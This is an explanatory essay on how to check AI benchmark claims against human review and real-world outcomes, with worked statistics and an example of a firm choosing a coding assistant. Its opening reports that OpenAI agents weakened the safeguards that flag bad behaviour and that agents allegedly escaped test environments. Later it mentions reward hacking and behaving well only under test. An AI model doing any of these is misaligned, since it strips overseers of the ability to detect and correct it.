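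Records of real use miss some failures. A programmer who notices a small mistake may fix it without telling anyone, and a mistake that nobody notices counts as a success. Waymo's crash statistics have an advantage because they draw on public crash reports, but most coding agents' errors produce no such report. The count also depends on monitoring. When OpenAI's agents weakened the safeguards that flag bad behaviour, they made further incidents less likely to appear in the company's records. Conversely, a company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even if its agents behaved better that year.

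Outside investigators can sometimes add to what a company discloses. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, AI agents escaped testing environments. Even if the count is accurate, it leaves out how many test runs took place and how serious each escape was.

Companies also choose which records to publish, what period they cover, how to define success and whether to publish again. OpenAI has published far more detail than Anthropic about success on delegated tasks, and it has argued that AI companies should have to track their progress towards self-improving AI publicly, but it gave no date for its own next update. If companies publish only when the figures are favourable, a series of honest reports can still show a misleading trend. A fixed publication schedule with definitions set in advance would prevent much of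 this, provided that companies also recalculated their old figures whenever they changed the method.

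## Combining benchmarks, human review and field data

Benchmark scores, reviewers' verdicts and records of real use can agree and still be wrong if the same fault affects them all. Triangulation means checking a claim with several methods whose errors have different causes. Campbell and Fiske set out the principle in 1959. They took agreement between similar methods as evidence only that a measurement is consistent, and required agreement between very different methods before calling it valid.

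Suppose a coding model's true success rate is 60%, and four benchmarks try to measure it. Each has an independent error of 4 points, which comes from its particular choice of tasks. All four also use tests that miss the same kinds of bad code, and this adds 10 points to every score. Averaging the four reduces the independent error to

4/√4 = 2 points

but leaves the bias at 10. The average will usually land close to 70%, so an analyst who looks at all four benchmarks will be more confident in the wrong answer. With a hundred such benchmarks, the independent error would be 0.4 points and the bias would still be 10.

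Reviewers who read the code don't depend on those tests. If they accept 58% of a sample, with a standard error of 4 points, their figure is 12 points below the benchmarks' average. The standard error of that gap is √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers have biases too, so the gap doesn't show which figure is wrong, but it is a reason for the analyst to read the patches that passed the tests but that reviewers rejected.

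Kearns argues that combining many separate benchmarks should improve an estimate of ability through the law of large numbers, even if each one has problems. This works only if the benchmarks' errors are independent. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) gives an example from education, where combining several language models, by unanimous vote or by weighting them by benchmark performance, moved the results further from students' learning outcomes. The models shared much of their error, which the study attributes largely to similar pretraining.

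Agreement between AI judges also needs caution, because clear instructions can make models agree with one another without making them right. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank improved the instructions for its automatic graders. On one test, GPT-5 and o3 then agreed almost perfectly (0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But GPT-4.1-mini, the judge whose accuracy the paper reports, matched the majority of three human experts only 82% of the time.

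### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale even if they never took the same test. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

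Scores from models that were run on both an old test and a new one can put the two tests on the same scale. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. By the formula, its capability is 22 points above the old test's difficulty and 13.9 points below the new test's, so the new test is about 36 points harder. A later model scores 80% on the new test and is never run on the old one. Its capability is about 50 points above the old test's difficulty, so its expected score there is 99%. The two models differ by 60 percentage points on the new test but would differ by only about nine on the old one.

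The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

The index can't remove a bias that its component benchmarks share. Suppose a company trains a model for the format of benchmarks in general, so that on every one it performs as if it were *b* points more capable. The exponent then contains

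α((*C* + *b*) − *D*)

and the fit reports *C* + *b* as the model's capability. Its predictions match the scores as well as before, so nothing in the data reveals the error. If *b* were the same for all models, comparisons between them would survive, but companies optimise to different degrees. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models for this reason. It adds that open-weight models may be optimised for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case their true lag behind proprietary models is larger than the index suggests.

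A fault in a single benchmark is easier to spot because a model's score on it will differ from the prediction. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They interpret this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. Leaked answers could also raise scores on one benchmark above the prediction, so the analyst still needs another kind of check to identify the cause.

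The 41 benchmarks also provide fewer than 41 independent checks. Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same scoring format tend to rank models similarly. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without adding new information. This helps explain how GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could be roughly level on ECI but 17 points apart when Epoch AI's staff graded their work.

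### Correcting automatic grades with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of automatic grades with a small random sample of human ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the method in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight later studies that apply such ideas to AI evaluation. In its simplest form:

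corrected pass rate = automatic rate on all outputs + (human rate − automatic rate) on the sample

Suppose a program grades 1,000 outputs and passes 80% of them. People review another 100, drawn at random from the same source. The program passes 78% of that sample and people pass 55%, so the program is too generous by 23 points. The corrected estimate is

80% + (55% − 78%) = 57%

The result is slightly above the reviewers' 55% because the program's grades suggest that their sample was a little harder than average.

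If people pass nothing that the program failed, they overturned exactly 23 of its 100 verdicts. The standard error then has one part from the human sample and one from the automatic grades:

√( 0.23 × 0.77/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/1,000 ) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points

The 100 human reviews alone would have a standard error of 5.0 points, so adding the thousand automatic grades reduces the error about as much as 28 extra reviews would. A million automatic grades would reduce it only to 4.2, because almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating how often people overturn the program's grades. Reviewing 400 outputs instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to about 2.5, as would keeping the 100 reviews and using a grader that people overturn only 5% of the time.

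A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the automatic grades get. In this example it would lower the standard error to about 4.1 points. It also protects against a very poor grader, which can make the simple version's estimate less precise than human review alone.

An LLM judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels required. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites a paper on this limit, subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data".

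The method treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so it retains any bias they have. It also needs a random sample, because people who review only the outputs that look suspicious will overturn too large a share of the verdicts, making the correction too large. The 23-point correction applies to one model on one kind of work, so a company needs fresh human grades for each new model, as the Center for AI Safety's experience with its automatic judge showed.

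### Does a better score predict a better outcome?

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether a drug helps patients live longer, so they may instead use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or more easily measured result such as tumour size. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a treatment can improve the surrogate while harming the patient, and that a surrogate that works in one group may fail in another.

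Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. A surrogate passes if, once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help them predict the outcome (*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, 2025). A company deciding whether to release a new version of an AI product needs to know whether changes that raise the benchmark score also tend to improve the outcome. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) proves that either condition can hold without the other, which makes Prentice's test the wrong one for this decision.

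To check whether a benchmark matches results with real users, a company can list its past changes, such as new models or rewritten prompts. For each one, it needs the difference in benchmark score and the result of an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. It then calculates how closely the two sets of effects match.

Noise makes the match look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support agent, the benchmark explains 60% of the variation in the true effects on users. Real differences between changes make up 80% of the variation in measured benchmark effects and 50% of the variation in measured user effects. The company would therefore observe only

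0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

or 24%. It can correct for this because it knows roughly how noisy each measurement is.

With the corrected relationship, the company can set a rule that limits the chance of a wrong decision to 10%. In the example, it releases a change without an A/B test if the score rises by at least 2.94 points, rejects it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points, and runs an A/B test otherwise. Even with this fairly good benchmark, the company can decide on only about 20% of changes without an A/B test.

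The rule can fail for several reasons. An automatic grader may be less accurate on one version's answers than on the other's. If it recognises good answers from the new version three percentage points less often, a real improvement of 2 points can appear as a decline of 0.25. Adding more tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Mixing different kinds of change can also mislead. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the benchmark predicts nothing within either group, yet the combined data have a squared correlation of 0.81.

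### What the few validation studies found

Developers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes that people use them to predict, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026). The clearest success among recent attempts is at Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues tested ten successive versions of an agent that handles questions about undelivered bank cards. Two versions that cut the failure rate in offline tests by about 20 to 25 points had the largest gains in customer satisfaction, 37 points on the bank's survey scale. A version that improved little in offline tests produced almost no gain in satisfaction.

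These tests were much closer to the job than a public benchmark is. For instance, they checked whether the agent failed to reissue a card. But ten versions of one agent are a small sample, and the bank used the test scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those.

Microsoft had less success with GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, which propose a programmer's next edit. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B tests. None of the correlations they display was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They analysed two phases separately, with at most ten tests in each. With ten tests, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant even without that correction, so the benchmarks may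 have some predictive value that the study could not establish.

In the first phase, the total score on one benchmark correlated at only 0.25 with the number of suggestions programmers accepted, but at 0.84 with the number they dismissed. The benchmark may partly measure how often a model makes suggestions, so a developer who optimised for it could end up with a model that interrupts programmers more.

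In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, which provided an unusual test of public coding benchmarks. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

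The share of pull requests merged within a week was itself close to saturated as an outcome measure. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so any model could add at most 7.3 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, so a merge is weak evidence that anyone else would have approved the code. The number of merged pull requests per week has no such ceiling, and it rose by 2.4% (−4.9% to 10.2%) among developers who upgraded, compared with those who did not. This result makes a large increase in output unlikely but is compatible with a modest one.

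Hua suspects that developers mostly delegate work the older model could already do. If so, the higher score may reflect a real ability that few of them were using. The study can't distinguish this explanation from an inflated score.

In the weakest case, the benchmark measured something different from the outcome. Schultzberg had a language model rate how informative 183 rewritten headlines were, then compared the ratings with readers' clicks. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the rewrites' effect on clicks, although both measurements were fairly precise. Under the release rule, every headline went to an A/B test, which was sensible given how little the ratings explained.

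### Matching the check to the fault

A tester with a limited budget should next check for the fault that would most affect the decision. The costs below are rough estimates for a coding assistant.

| Distortion | Source that exposes it | Cost | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys or strict graders | Experts who read both passes and failures | Hours to days | Faults the experts also miss |
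| Leaked questions | New tasks written after training | Days to weeks | Practice on the same type of task |
| Training for the test format | The same work in another format, or equal training for all models | Low for a new format, high for training | Models that outsiders can't train |
| A lucky best result | A repeat test of the released version | Low | A bias that both tests share |
| Reward hacking | People who read what the agent did | Hours to days | Well-hidden cheating |
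| Poor quality that tests miss | Blind review by maintainers | About 15 minutes per patch | Reviewers' tastes, and faults that appear later |
| Good behaviour only in tests | Comparison with similar situations in real use | Moderate, if logs exist | Failures that nobody recorded |
| Rare serious failures | Staged emergencies and incident reports | High | Situations that nobody imagined |
| Tasks unlike the firm's own | A private test, then a randomised field trial | Weeks to months | People who refuse to take part |

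No row covers everything, and some checks miss the same problems. For example, a private test with automatic grading can miss the same bad code as a public one.

### Choosing a coding assistant

Suppose a firm with 400 programmers uses assistant A. A vendor offers assistant B, which scores ten points higher on a public bug-fixing benchmark and would cost an extra 1% of the programmers' pay. Before collecting evidence, the firm writes down that it will switch only if B increases finished work by more than 1% without increasing the number of serious faults.

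It makes sense to start with the quick, harmless checks. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for medical AI, modelled on the phases of a clinical trial. The firm can read public benchmark results in an afternoon and use them to rule out assistants that are far behind, but not to choose between A and B.

The second step is a private test built from 200 of the firm's own recent issues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests drawing such tasks from real prompts, accepted changes and review outcomes, though it admits that the evidence for this practice is thin. Suppose A solves 120 tasks and B solves 144, a lead of 12 points. B solved 44 tasks that A failed, and A solved 20 that B failed. Since both attempted the same tasks, only these 64 affect the comparison, and the standard error of the lead is

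√(44 + 20 − 24²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

Luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a 12-point lead.

Next, maintainers review both assistants' patches for 100 of the tasks, chosen at random, without knowing which assistant wrote each patch. At 15 minutes per patch, this takes 50 hours. They accept 46 of A's patches and 48 of B's. They accept only B's patch in 16 tasks and only A's in 14, so B's lead is 2 points with a standard error of 5.5. The true lead could be anywhere from about −9 to 13 points, so the test result could still be right, but the firm no longer has reason to feel sure about it.

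The reviewers' comments are more useful than the totals. Suppose they often rejected B's patches because B had edited unrelated files. The tests could not detect this fault, and it may be easy to fix. The firm adds an instruction against it and has the maintainers check some of the 100 tasks they have not yet seen.

The firm then tries B on real work. Gupta and colleagues began each release with 1% to 5% of traffic, and the firm also starts small, giving B to 20 programmers for two weeks to look for obvious problems. It then randomly assigns half of all programmers to each assistant for six weeks. The main outcome is the number of changes that another programmer approved and that are still in place 30 days later. This measure avoids the ceiling in Hua's study.

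Suppose programmers complete an average of five such changes a week, and their individual averages have a standard deviation of three. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

3 × √(2/200) = 0.3 changes a week, or 6%

A standard error of 6% is too large to detect a gain of a few per cent. But the firm knows how productive each person was before the trial. If that earlier productivity has a correlation of 0.8 with output during the trial, adjusting for it multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which reduces it to 3.6%.

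In the trial, B produced 4% more finished work, with a 95% interval from about −3% to 11%, which is not significant by the usual standard. But if the firm had no strong expectation beforehand, the chance that the true gain exceeds the 1% cost is about 80%. Adopting B on that evidence is reasonable because the firm can switch back next quarter.

Serious faults need a stricter standard. B's group completed about 6,000 changes without causing a serious outage, but the true rate could be as high as one in 2,000. The firm therefore still requires a person's approval before either assistant changes a live database, and it stages failed database updates to see how B responds.

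### When the sources disagree

The field trial might instead have shown no gain. If programmers had hardly used B, the trial would be weak evidence of its ability. If they had used it only for simple fixes that A could also handle, the firm could try giving it harder work. If B had written more code but people had taken longer to review it, a better model wouldn't help until the firm sped up its reviews. The firm can distinguish these cases from its logs if it recorded usage, type of task and review time from the start.

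*CodeReviewBench* (2026) uses disagreement in this way to evaluate tools that comment on programmers' code. It compares results on 50 pull requests labelled by experts with developers' reactions on more than 500,000. A tool that does badly on the expert set is missing real problems. A tool that does well on the expert set but badly with developers is finding real problems that people ignore, perhaps because of how it presents them. Rankings by precision, the share of a tool's comments that are useful, were fairly similar in the two settings (a correlation of 0.69). Rankings by F1, which also counts how many problems a tool misses, were almost unrelated (−0.05), so an F1 ranking from the expert set is a poor guide to the ranking in practice.

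Field results can also change when the model stays the same, and a benchmark of the model alone cannot predict such a change. With one version of the Copilot model, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than before. Gong and colleagues then changed how the editor handled and displayed that model's suggestions. In a second A/B test, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions than with the old system, though this result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

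### When to retire a test

The firm will need its private test again for the next assistant, so it should decide now when to stop trusting the test's rankings. The test is saturated once the leading assistants' scores differ by less than the standard error and most of their failures are on faulty tasks. The firm then needs harder tasks for ranking, but it can keep the old ones for checking updates.

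Faulty grading is a reason to withdraw the scores until someone repairs the test. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites an audit of the top 30 SWE-bench agents in which about one in five "solved" patches was wrong but had passed weak tests. At that error rate, one agent could lead another by a few points only because more of its wrong patches passed. A practical rule is to suspend comparisons when the share of doubtful verdicts is larger than the lead the firm cares about.

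When tasks leak, the firm has to replace them. A private test becomes less private every time the firm sends it to a vendor's model, unless the vendor agrees not to keep the data. The firm could replace a quarter of the tasks every six months and run its current assistant on both versions of the test before dropping the old tasks, so that the scores stay comparable.

The firm should also drop a test that no longer predicts results in use, but this failure is the hardest to notice. If the firm trusts its test enough to install any update with a high enough score and skip the field trial, it stops collecting the outcomes that would show the test had failed. Schultzberg recommends still sending a random share of these approved changes to a trial. The firm could do this with one update in five.

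Few firms will have enough updates to estimate the relationship well on their own. In Schultzberg's simulations, a release rule based on 100 past changes exceeded its intended 5% error rate about a fifth of the time. A firm that tests four updates a year would need 25 years to collect that many. Vendors run far more A/B tests than their customers, so they could validate a benchmark much sooner if they published all the results, including those for changes that failed.
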